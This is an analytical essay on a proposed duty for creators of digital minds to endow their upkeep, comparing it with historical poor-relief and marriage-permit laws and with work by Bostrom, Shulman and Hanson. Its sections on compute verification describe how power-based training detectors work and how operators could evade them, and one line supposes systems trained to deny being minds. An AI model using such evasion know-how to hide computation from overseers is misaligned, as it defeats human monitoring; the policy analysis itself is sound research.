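East Hoathly even paid a man to marry. In February 1757 Ann Durrant, who had legal settlement there, was pregnant by George Hyland, a widower from neighbouring Laughton who had the use of only one arm. Laughton was already supporting at least one of his children. Its officers offered 40 shillings for the birth and 18 pence a week for the baby, but East Hoathly refused because a wedding would make Laughton responsible for the whole family. Hyland kept changing his mind between a bond and a wedding, and his price rose. He finally married Durrant for £6 10s, five stone of beef, a ring and a wedding breakfast. To be rid of the family, East Hoathly gave up weekly payments that would have come to £27 6s over seven years. It began sending them back to Laughton the day after the wedding.

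## How an endowment duty for creators of digital minds would work

The case for an endowment duty starts from how quickly digital minds could be copied. Someone with enough computer hardware might be able to make a thousand copies of one in an afternoon. The Austrian army dealt with one marriage at a time, and even then a couple needed years to have a large family.

### Why an equal share runs out

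Suppose a government sets aside 1,000,000 units of money a year for digital minds and divides it equally. With 1,000 minds, each receives 1,000 units. If every mind makes one copy of itself, there are 2,000 minds and each receives 500 units. After ten doublings in total, there are 1,024,000 minds and each receives slightly less than one unit.

A growing fund would not help much. If it grew by 3 per cent a year and the minds doubled every month, it would grow by only about 2.5 per cent during the ten months that the ten doublings would take. Bostrom (2009) points out that average income can rise in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population. He put human population growth at just over 1 per cent a year and economic growth at about 3 per cent. At those rates, the economy grows nearly eightfold in the roughly 70 years the population takes to double.

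Equal sharing also gives a creator little reason to stop making new minds. When a 1,001st mind joins, each share falls from 1,000 units a year to about 999. A creator who is one of the first 1,000 minds loses about one unit a year, while the other 999 together lose about 998.

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be much cheaper to support than humans. If both drew an equal basic income from the same fund, that income would fall below what a human needs and towards what a digital mind needs. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most would not help humans either, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

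### What a creator would have to set aside

An endowment duty moves the cost from the shared fund to the creator. Suppose a mind costs 1,000 units a year to run, capital earns 2 per cent a year, and a trustee pays the bill at the end of each year. For permanent support, the interest alone has to cover the bill, so the creator must provide 1,000 ÷ 0.02, or 50,000 units.

Support for a fixed period costs less, because the trustee can spend the capital as well as the interest. For a yearly cost *c*, a return *r* and *n* years, the creator needs *c* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) ÷ *r*. Thirty years of support costs about 22,400 units, after which the mind needs another source of income.

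A creator with 1,000,000 units can therefore endow at most 20 permanent minds, or 44 minds for thirty years each. The 20 minds could copy themselves, but each copy would need its own 50,000 units. A mind that worked and saved 1,000 units a year at 2 per cent interest would take about 35 years to pay for one copy, so it would make little difference whether the copying itself took a second or a week.

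The maximum number of minds a society can permanently endow is the capital available for endowments, multiplied by the rate of return and divided by the yearly cost of running one mind. If the capital grows by 5 per cent and running costs stay the same, the limit rises by 5 per cent. If running costs also fall by 20 per cent in the same year, it rises by about 31 per cent, provided trustees can put the surplus from older endowments towards new minds. The duty therefore allows a very large population if wealth grows fast enough or hardware becomes cheap enough.

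### When the money falls short

These sums assume a stable return, constant running costs and a trust that someone can enforce.

If the return drops from 2 to 1 per cent, the endowment of 50,000 earns only 500 a year, and a trustee who goes on paying 1,000 will use up the capital in about 70 years. If the trust instead loses a fifth of its capital just after the mind's creation, then earns 2 per cent and still pays 1,000 a year, the money runs out after about 81 years. A creator could pay in more than 50,000 as a reserve, or the trustee could run the mind more slowly in bad years. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware budget. If that also holds at lower speeds, half the income would pay for roughly half the speed.

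Rising costs have much the same effect as falling returns. If running costs rise by 1 per cent a year, the 50,000 again lasts about 70 years, and the creator would have needed 100,000 to make the support permanent. If costs rise as fast as the capital grows, no sum can make the support permanent. This could happen if a growing number of minds competed for the same energy and hardware. If costs fell instead, the endowment would leave a surplus.

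A mind could also increase its own costs by running faster. At ten times normal speed it would need about 10,000 units a year, and an endowment meant to be permanent would last a little over five calendar years, which the mind would experience as about 53. A rule that guaranteed permanent support would have to specify how fast the mind may run as well as the size of the endowment.

A creator could also evade the duty by lending the mind its endowment, much as an officer might borrow his deposit. The mind would then have 50,000 in trust and a debt of 50,000. The authority would have to subtract such debts before it approved the endowment. The mind would also need the right to sue the trustee, or a guardian who could do so for it.

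Creators could avoid paying by making copies in secret. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, which they accept means monitoring privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and discard its memory of everything else. But they expect that cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

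A creator might not know that the duty applied. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that developers often generate large numbers of artificial agents while training a system, and that nobody knows how sophisticated such agents can become before they are sentient. If a training run produced 10,000 agents that counted as minds, endowing them permanently would cost 500 million units. The developer would have to find this money before the run, possibly without knowing that it would create any minds.

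### Copies that live on their wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes what might happen without such a duty. He imagines that people learn to copy human brains into software, creating "uploads", before they can write an equally intelligent program from scratch. One upload, a contract lawyer, has no strong feelings about having copies of herself, and someone offers to pay for one. Hanson thinks she might agree if the copy's wages, plus interest on any wealth it started with, would cover an acceptable standard of living.

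If that standard costs 1,000 units a year and the interest rate is 2 per cent, the copy's wage determines how much it must start with.

| Copy's yearly wage | Starting wealth needed |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | −25,000 (a debt) |
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 30,000 |
| 0 | 50,000 |

While wages are high, a copy can start life in debt and still consider its life worth living. Investors would therefore lend money to make more copies, the copies would compete for work, and wages would fall. Hanson expects wages for contract lawyers to drop quickly to about the lowest that any one uploaded lawyer will accept, and copies of that upload to do much of the work. Over many rounds of copying, competition would favour minds that value life even when it is hard, and income could approach subsistence, the minimum a mind needs to keep working.

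An endowment duty would require the creator to provide the 50,000 in the last row, however much the copy could earn. Fewer copies would exist, and none would depend on wages to survive. But the duty would not necessarily protect the people who compete with them for work, because a mind whose running costs are already covered can afford to work for almost nothing.

Hanson would probably think the duty too strict. It would rule out a copy that could earn 1,500 units a year and would be glad to exist, because nobody had 50,000 to spare. He compares uploads that choose to make many poorer copies rather than one rich one to parents who accept the expense of children. If politicians had to act, he would rather they taxed uploads and copies than forbade them. He would give the money to people who would otherwise lose out, whereas an endowment would go to the copy. Hanson admits that his tax, counted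 per copy, would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

Hanson's argument is strongest for minds that can support themselves, but their wages may fall. A copy that earns 1,500 today will earn less once other investors make copies too, and it must still repay its loan. Hanson accepts that some copies would run out of money and be evicted from their "brain and body" by their owners or landlords. He expects competition to favour minds that regard this as little worse than forgetting a party.

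### Who has proposed a condition on creating minds

The clearest proposal is still Shulman and Bostrom's bond. They ask what rules people would accept for themselves if humans could have a baby every few minutes, since without limits a few parents could bankrupt the welfare system. They also hold that a mind's moral status does not depend on whether it runs on neurons or silicon, and conclude that a restriction that would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce this quickly may also be acceptable for digital minds that can.

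This argument supports some limit on numbers, but it does not favour a bond over the quota of permits that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* mentions alongside it. A quota would also protect the welfare budget, without requiring the creator to provide anything for the new mind. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the paper suggests that restrictions on digital minds' reproduction are probably both permissible and a good idea, but the paper's own wording is more cautious.

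Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn come close to the same proposal. They observe that in many rich countries people may have as many children as they can, and the state supports any children whose parents do not. They think this system would quickly collapse if parents could create any number of digital children and some were always keener to do so than others. Societies would have to either make would-be parents "meet certain conditions" first or risk vast numbers of minds that receive only what they need to work and are shut down when they no longer cover their costs. Bostrom and colleagues prefer conditions but do not say what they should be, so a proof of means would satisfy their wording as well as an endowment would.

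Bostrom and Shulman write that freedom of reproduction will need "adaptation" for AI systems with superhuman reproductive abilities. They compare this to campaign finance laws that limit how billionaires use their freedom of speech. Apart from any concern about public budgets, they say the law should prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives, because companies and states may create minds without the sympathy that parents usually feel for a child. They place a moral obligation to consider an AI's welfare on its original developer and on whoever starts a particular copy. An endowment duty would have to settle which of the two pays. Bostrom and Shulman offer all these points tentatively and do not propose an endowment.

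Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) touches on the subject only briefly, noting in brackets during a discussion of a possible worldwide treaty that a guaranteed standard of living "would require some form of population control". Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom describes a future in which most humans live very poorly on savings or state subsidies, surrounded by technology they can't afford. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's post on that part of the book, is less gloomy, arguing that humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it and did not multiply too fast themselves.

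In the comments on that post, one reader asks whether each family of copies could be responsible for itself, with members free to copy themselves as often as they liked but required to sustain every copy. Another commenter answers that this is already the usual arrangement in a simple market economy. A third suggests giving each family a fixed basic income and a fixed number of votes, however many members it has.

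The fixed income would protect outsiders but not the new minds. A family with 10,000 units a year could support ten members on 1,000 each or a hundred on 100 each, and the rule would allow either. Critics in the discussion point out that most minds could end up in the crowded families. They also ask when a copy has changed enough to leave its family and claim its own income. If copies could leave freely, families would multiply and the fund would run out as before. The scheme's supporter therefore proposes a yearly quota of departures, tied to economic growth.

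Elsewhere online, people have discussed requiring creators to provide the necessary resources before they make anyone new. This would shrink only the creators' own share of the world's wealth, which would remove the incentive problem in the equal fund. These short comments do not set out a full policy or explain who would hold the money.

### When digital minds might exist, and what the law requires

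For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. That scope is narrower than a definition that includes any digital mind with interests of its own. The median estimates were as follows.

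| Digital minds created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The experts also expected fast growth. Their median estimates implied that, if the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, digital minds would together have the capacity for welfare of a billion humans within five years. If each had the capacity of one human, their number would have to double about thirty times, or once every two months, to grow from one to a billion. Permanent endowments for all of them would cost 50 trillion units at the prices used above.

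Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also cite a larger survey in which the median estimates of both AI researchers and the American public put the chance of digital minds by 2050 at 50%. This agrees with their own figure for 2050, which makes that figure somewhat less likely to be a result of whom they sampled. But nobody has a record of past forecasts about machine consciousness to check any of these numbers against.

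No government or international organisation was known to have a plan in early 2025 for the possible arrival of digital minds. Neither the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act nor the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI, addresses them. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that it was too early even to call for government regulation, given how little anyone knew. This survey may have missed a law or draft rule from 2026, but none of the proposals described here cites an existing law that requires the creator of a digital mind to provide for it.

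## Where the comparison with digital minds holds and where it fails

No author seems to have compared an endowment duty with the German marriage laws or with Malthus's plan to withhold relief, though writers on digital minds do use his theory of population. Shulman and Bostrom write that "Malthusian population growth" among digital minds would make their claims on public money "effectively insatiable". A post on Econlib sums up Hanson's forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought that growing populations could make people richer. In that forecast, humans stay rich because they own land, capital and robots, while intelligent machines earn only enough to keep running. None of these writers discusses what governments did when they feared such growth among humans, so the lessons drawn here from that history are new, except where credited to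 someone.

### Recognising a mind

Württemberg's councils controlled weddings because they couldn't control births, and many couples who were refused permission to marry had children anyway. A law on digital minds could apply directly to running a mind, without a stand-in like marriage, because a mind stored on a disk does nothing until someone gives it hardware and power.

To enforce an endowment duty, an inspector would have to recognise a digital mind. A village could see every baby but had no direct way to prevent one, whereas whoever controls the hardware can stop a digital mind from running but may not be able to tell that it is there. Bostrom and Shulman describe considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status.

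Without an agreed test, an authority would probably fall back on a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of chips or calculations. Creators could then stay below the limit, much as couples had children without marrying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar problem about rules for powerful AI systems. Even if inspectors can prove that a developer stayed under a limit on operations, someone still has to show that the limit serves its purpose.

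### What inspectors can measure

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check both that the computing an operator declares is what the operator claims and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. They describe six kinds of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. They think states could eventually check large-scale computing in this way, though many of the devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

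In one method, which resembles an audit, inspectors add up the computing they have confirmed and compare it with the total the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that declared and actual figures can differ for innocent reasons. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator might declare 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector would have to decide whether the difference came from repetition or from something hidden.

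Measuring electricity use has shown promise for detecting training, the stage in which a developer adjusts a model using data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current that one AI chip drew. His detector, given examples of permitted work only, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings that contained prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in the power use of a whole data centre. In simulations, their method found at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

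These methods would be less useful for enforcing an endowment duty. Kimpson counts inference, which means running a finished model, as permitted work, and running copies of a finished digital mind would presumably be inference too. The detector might therefore reveal the training of a new kind of mind but miss the copies made afterward. It would be more useful for minds that come into existence during training. Even then, it depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and an operator who corrupts that recording can prevent detection without setting off an alarm.

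Small operations would also be harder to check. Baker and colleagues consider computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They write that checking smaller uses would need more precise methods and could intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Small operations could also fall within a sensor's margin of error. If a data centre could run 10,000 minds and inspectors could measure its computing to within 1 per cent, it might run 100 minds unnoticed. If permanent support costs 50,000 units per mind, as in the earlier example, the creator would avoid paying 5 million units.

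Baker and colleagues think chip features and devices on the network might work at a smaller scale, because they could show all the code and data a chip handles. Whistleblowers would be less help, since a small operation needs few people. The power to look inside every computer could also be abused. The Esslingen police repeatedly entered Jacob Gerber's home to enforce the marriage rule, and inspectors looking for hidden minds could have reason to search far more widely.

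### What counts as secure support

The Württemberg councils accepted a farm or a workshop as proof of means but not a factory wage, however good. An endowment duty that counted only capital would favor property over wages in the same way, and would rule out even a copy that could easily live on its wages.

Distrusting wages may be more justified for digital minds than it was for labourers. The councils feared that an employer would dismiss a worker, but one more mason in a village hardly changed what masons earned. If copying drives down digital workers' pay, as Hanson expects, a creator could honestly show that a copy would earn a good wage, but the copy might no longer earn it a year later.

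A less rigid duty could accept some guaranteed income, as Tyrol seems to have done when applicants produced an employer's certificate of long-term work. Suppose an employer guarantees a mind 1,000 units a year for ten years, enough to cover its running costs. At 2 per cent interest, the creator would still have to deposit about 41,000 units to cover those costs after the tenth year. The contract lowers the endowment by only 18 per cent, because most of the cost of permanent support falls after the contract ends.

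Someone also has to decide what the support should pay for. Bostrom and Shulman write that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human. Officials who modelled the standard on human needs might charge for things a digital mind doesn't want and leave out something it does. They could easily correct a wrong electricity price, but a mistake about what makes a digital mind's life good would be harder to notice.

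### Who decides and who pays

A commune that refused a marriage might avoid paying years of poor relief. A government that promised every digital mind a basic income would have a similar reason to refuse new minds, or to demand a larger endowment than they needed. The decision should therefore rest with a body that doesn't pay for the minds it approves, like the higher authority that let Magdalene Schneider and Wendelin Raidt marry.

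The International Atomic Energy Agency is a modern example of separating such powers. Baker and colleagues note that it checks whether countries comply with nuclear rules but mostly leaves enforcement to states. An agency for digital minds could check that an endowment was in place while a separate trustee held the money.

An endowment should also reduce the motive to refuse new minds, because a mind with enough money of its own costs the public nothing. But if many digital minds gained the vote, a government could still refuse new ones for fear of losing an election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who made voting copies of themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. This would remove most of the political advantage of making copies, and so most of the political reason to refuse them.

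Existing workers might want strict rules too. Hanson expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, so they can control the price of their labour. Such a family would benefit from a high endowment requirement if it already had enough workers and its competitors didn't. The guilds of Württemberg had a similar interest in limiting the number of masters. A single family would find it harder to influence a national agency than a village, but organised industries influence national agencies too.

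### When an authority finds an unendowed mind

The German rules made children illegitimate by barring their parents from marrying, and Malthus's plan would have denied children relief because of when their parents married. Under an endowment duty, a mind whose creator had not paid could fare worse, because the authority could turn it off.

| What the authority does | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
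| Shuts the mind down and erases it | The mind |
| Stores it without running it | The mind, perhaps only for a time |
| Lets it run only while it earns enough | The mind, if its wages fall |
| Runs it at public expense | Taxpayers |
| Takes an endowment from the creator | The creator, if the authority can find one with money |

Only the last option puts the loss on the person who broke the rule. But in London only about a fifth of the fathers of illegitimate children paid for them, and an anonymous creator could be harder to find than a father. Taxpayers would then have to support the mind if the authority wanted to protect it. If they always did so, creators could leave minds for the public to support, as the labourer in Malthus's story considered leaving his six children to the parish.

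An authority might be able to store an unendowed digital mind while it looked for the creator or for someone willing to pay, whereas a parish could not put off feeding a hungry infant. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information about today's most advanced AI systems to restore them later, and suggest that developers might spend about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on it. But because storage is so cheap and a stored mind can't complain, the search might never end, and a mind that is never restarted has lost as much as one that is erased.

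Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a penalty that would fall on the copies themselves. After illegal mass copying, they write, the law might limit the copies' political power compared with that of similar minds. They want to remove the incentive to manufacture voters. That is a better reason than Malthus had for his penalty, because a copy that could vote might give its creator what the creator broke the law to get. But the penalty would still give two identical minds different rights because one had a law-abiding creator. Sharing the creator's vote among the copies would put more of the burden on the creator.

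Hanson also mentions holding all copies of a mind responsible for what any one of them does. The copies could pay fines and insure themselves against each other's conduct. Applied to the endowment duty, this rule would require the other copies to support an abandoned one and would give them a reason to stop illegal copying. It resembles the use of sureties in English bastardy bonds, except that William Tasker chose to sign for his friend, while a copy that had never agreed to the arrangement could have to pay for a stranger who shared its past.

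### Moving the computation abroad

Many people who couldn't marry in Württemberg emigrated, some as far as America. A digital mind could cross a border much faster, as data. Hanson wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually develop uploads even if others banned them, so a ban would only delay the change. He also told Gizmodo that minimum-wage laws could raise the pay of emulated minds, but warned of the effect on the places that enacted them.

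An endowment duty would raise costs in much the same way, which would give creators a reason to choose a country without one. Bostrom and Shulman argue that the most ethically concerned companies and countries should not burden themselves so heavily that they fall behind, and would prefer that several countries act together. They also expect that organisations made up of many minds with the same goal could spread across countries and survive the actions of any one state.

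Hardware is less mobile than the software it runs. A creator who sends a thousand minds abroad needs chips and electricity there, and a large data centre takes time to build. Baker and colleagues suggest that satellite images could supplement other ways of finding data centres, but warn that learning what a data centre does is much harder than finding it. If only a few countries had enough hardware, an agreement among them might cover most large-scale copying, but it would leave out smaller creators.

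The comparison also fails in how the authorities regarded emigration. Antonia Wittel's departure for America was a success for the commune that paid for her journey. A government that wanted only to protect its basic income could also count it a success when minds run elsewhere. But if the duty exists to protect the new mind, it fails when the creator moves the mind to a country where nobody has to provide for it.

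A country could try applying the duty to any mind whose work a company sold within its borders, even if the mind ran abroad. Foreign creators who wanted to sell there would then have a reason to pay. But a contract drafted abroad by an unendowed digital lawyer looks the same as any other contract, so customs officers could not enforce the rule by inspecting the product. They would need records from the country where the lawyer ran.

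### Copying without a biological limit

Married women in their twenties in the three Württemberg communities had about one child every two years. Because of this natural limit, a commune could make many mistakes without being ruined. If a rule stopped 99 of 100 couples and the last couple had ten children, the commune might have to support ten more children, instead of the thousand it might have had if every couple had ten.

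Suppose an endowment duty stops 99 of 100 creators, but the last one makes a single mind and doubles the number every month. After twenty months, that creator has made over a million unendowed minds, far more than the number of children a hundred large families could have had.

The speed of copying strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's case for a limit, but it also makes a limit less useful if some creators evade it. Historians can disagree about how much the Württemberg rule reduced births, but even a modest reduction made some difference to a village. A duty on copying that most creators obeyed might make almost no difference to the total number of minds, because the remaining creators could make copies so quickly.

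The evader in this example needs hardware for a million minds, though, and would probably run out long before then. The number of illegal minds therefore depends on how much computing someone can hide. Hiding it may also take extra computing. Kimpson and colleagues found one way of disguising training that often worked over short periods, but in their small-scale tests it required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. This figure is for training, so it doesn't show how much extra computing it would take to hide finished minds.

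People will probably be able to hide more computing in the future. Baker and colleagues expect that what now takes industrial equipment may one day run on consumer hardware. People other than creators would also be a danger. Hanson fears that pirates could steal a single copy of an upload, make millions more from it, and torture them into working as slaves in hidden places. No endowment would help those copies, because the thief would never apply for permission and the creator might already have paid the full endowment for the original mind.

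### When the creator is a firm

The couples who came before the councils mostly wanted a family, and the workers' associations of 1865 defended having one as a natural right. A firm that wants a thousand digital accountants can't make the same claim. If an authority turns it down, its owners lose profit, but nobody spends years apart from a partner. An expensive condition on firms is therefore easier to justify than the marriage rule was, and firms can pass the cost of an endowment on to their customers.

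Firms might also respond to the rule more predictably. Malthus's threat could deter only parents who thought ahead, while a firm normally works out what its workers will cost before it creates them. But firms can avoid a debt in ways a mason couldn't. A parent company could set up a small subsidiary, have it create the minds, and let it go bankrupt when the bill for their support arrived. This is a good reason to collect the money before the minds exist, as the Austrian army collected money from its officers before they married.

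Some creators will be individuals. A person might want a digital child, or an upload might want a copy of herself for company. An upload who lived on her wages and had saved 10,000 units would be in much the same position as Jakob with his 200 gulden. The duty would prevent her from making the copy, while a firm with plenty of capital could make as many minds as it could afford, including ones that nobody there cared about. A lower requirement for a first copy would help her, but it would also give firms a reason to present their workers as the first copies of a thousand private individuals.

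### What the money can and can't do

A Württemberg couple kept the savings they showed the council, whereas an endowment passes to the new mind. How much the endowment helps that mind depends on what the law lets it own.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AIs able to do most human work should have property and contract rights because this would produce better economic results. It doesn't propose an endowment, but such rights would let a digital mind own one and hire someone to sue a dishonest trustee. If the law treated the mind as property, its money could belong to the mind's owner.

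An endowment also would not protect a digital mind from cruelty. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds invisibly inside a computer. They suggest that something like child protective services may be necessary. A permanent endowment could even prolong a miserable mind's suffering by paying to keep it running. The authority would have to examine the mind's welfare as well as its finances.

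Another problem arises if the creator can erase the mind. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to very frequent replacement of older minds with newer ones that produce more on the same hardware. Suppose the creator gets the endowment back each time. A mind endowed with 50,000 units lives on the interest for a year, then the creator erases it and uses the same 50,000 to endow its replacement. Over fifty years, the creator can use a single endowment to create fifty successive minds that each live for a year.

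If the firm forfeits the money when it erases a mind, those fifty minds cost it 2.5 million units, so it has a strong reason to keep the old ones. The forfeited money could support minds whose creators had not paid, but then the managers of that fund would gain whenever a firm erased a well-endowed mind, much as an English parish gained when a child covered by a lump sum died young. It would probably be better to forbid the firm to erase a mind that wants to continue, and to use the endowment to support it elsewhere.

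### The reply for a duty and the reply against it

Defenders of an endowment duty can argue that the marriage rule failed because it controlled weddings instead of births and transferred no money to the child. An endowment duty such as Shulman and Bostrom's proposed bond would avoid both faults.

This is a good reply to the argument that making parents prove their means merely harms children. *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* found that the laws reduced marriages much more than births, as one would expect if the fault lay in targeting marriage. But the reply covers only part of the history. Controlling births directly would not have stopped people from emigrating, and a payment to the child would not have stopped the guilds from wanting fewer masters. The officers' deposit did set money aside, but the Austrian army still had to deal with borrowed capital and worthless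 security.

Sceptics can answer that evasion and local self-interest would therefore return even under a better-designed rule. Someone has to set the size of the endowment, and a small change can exclude many minds. A creator with 1,000,000 units can pay for 20 permanent minds at 50,000 each but only 12 at 80,000. An authority could claim to be raising the endowment out of caution when its real aim was to protect existing workers, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Hanson adds to the sceptics' case by arguing that delaying uploads would make the eventual change more sudden and more unequal. He also thinks that especially heavy taxes on uploads might make conflict with them more likely.

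Defenders can answer the complaint about price by saying that the authority could publish its formula, along with the running costs, interest rate and reserve it assumed, and that a creator could challenge any of these in court. Württemberg couples could also appeal, but they had to argue over the vague phrase "sufficient livelihood" and over their own reputations.

The precedents are less helpful on evasion. A creator owes nothing if its system isn't a mind, so every creator has a reason to deny having made one, and might even train the system to deny being one. English fathers could deny that a baby was theirs, but the parish knew the baby existed. An authority could presume that any system above a certain size was a mind unless its creator proved otherwise. But the rule would again depend on a proxy, and creators would have a reason to build just below that size.
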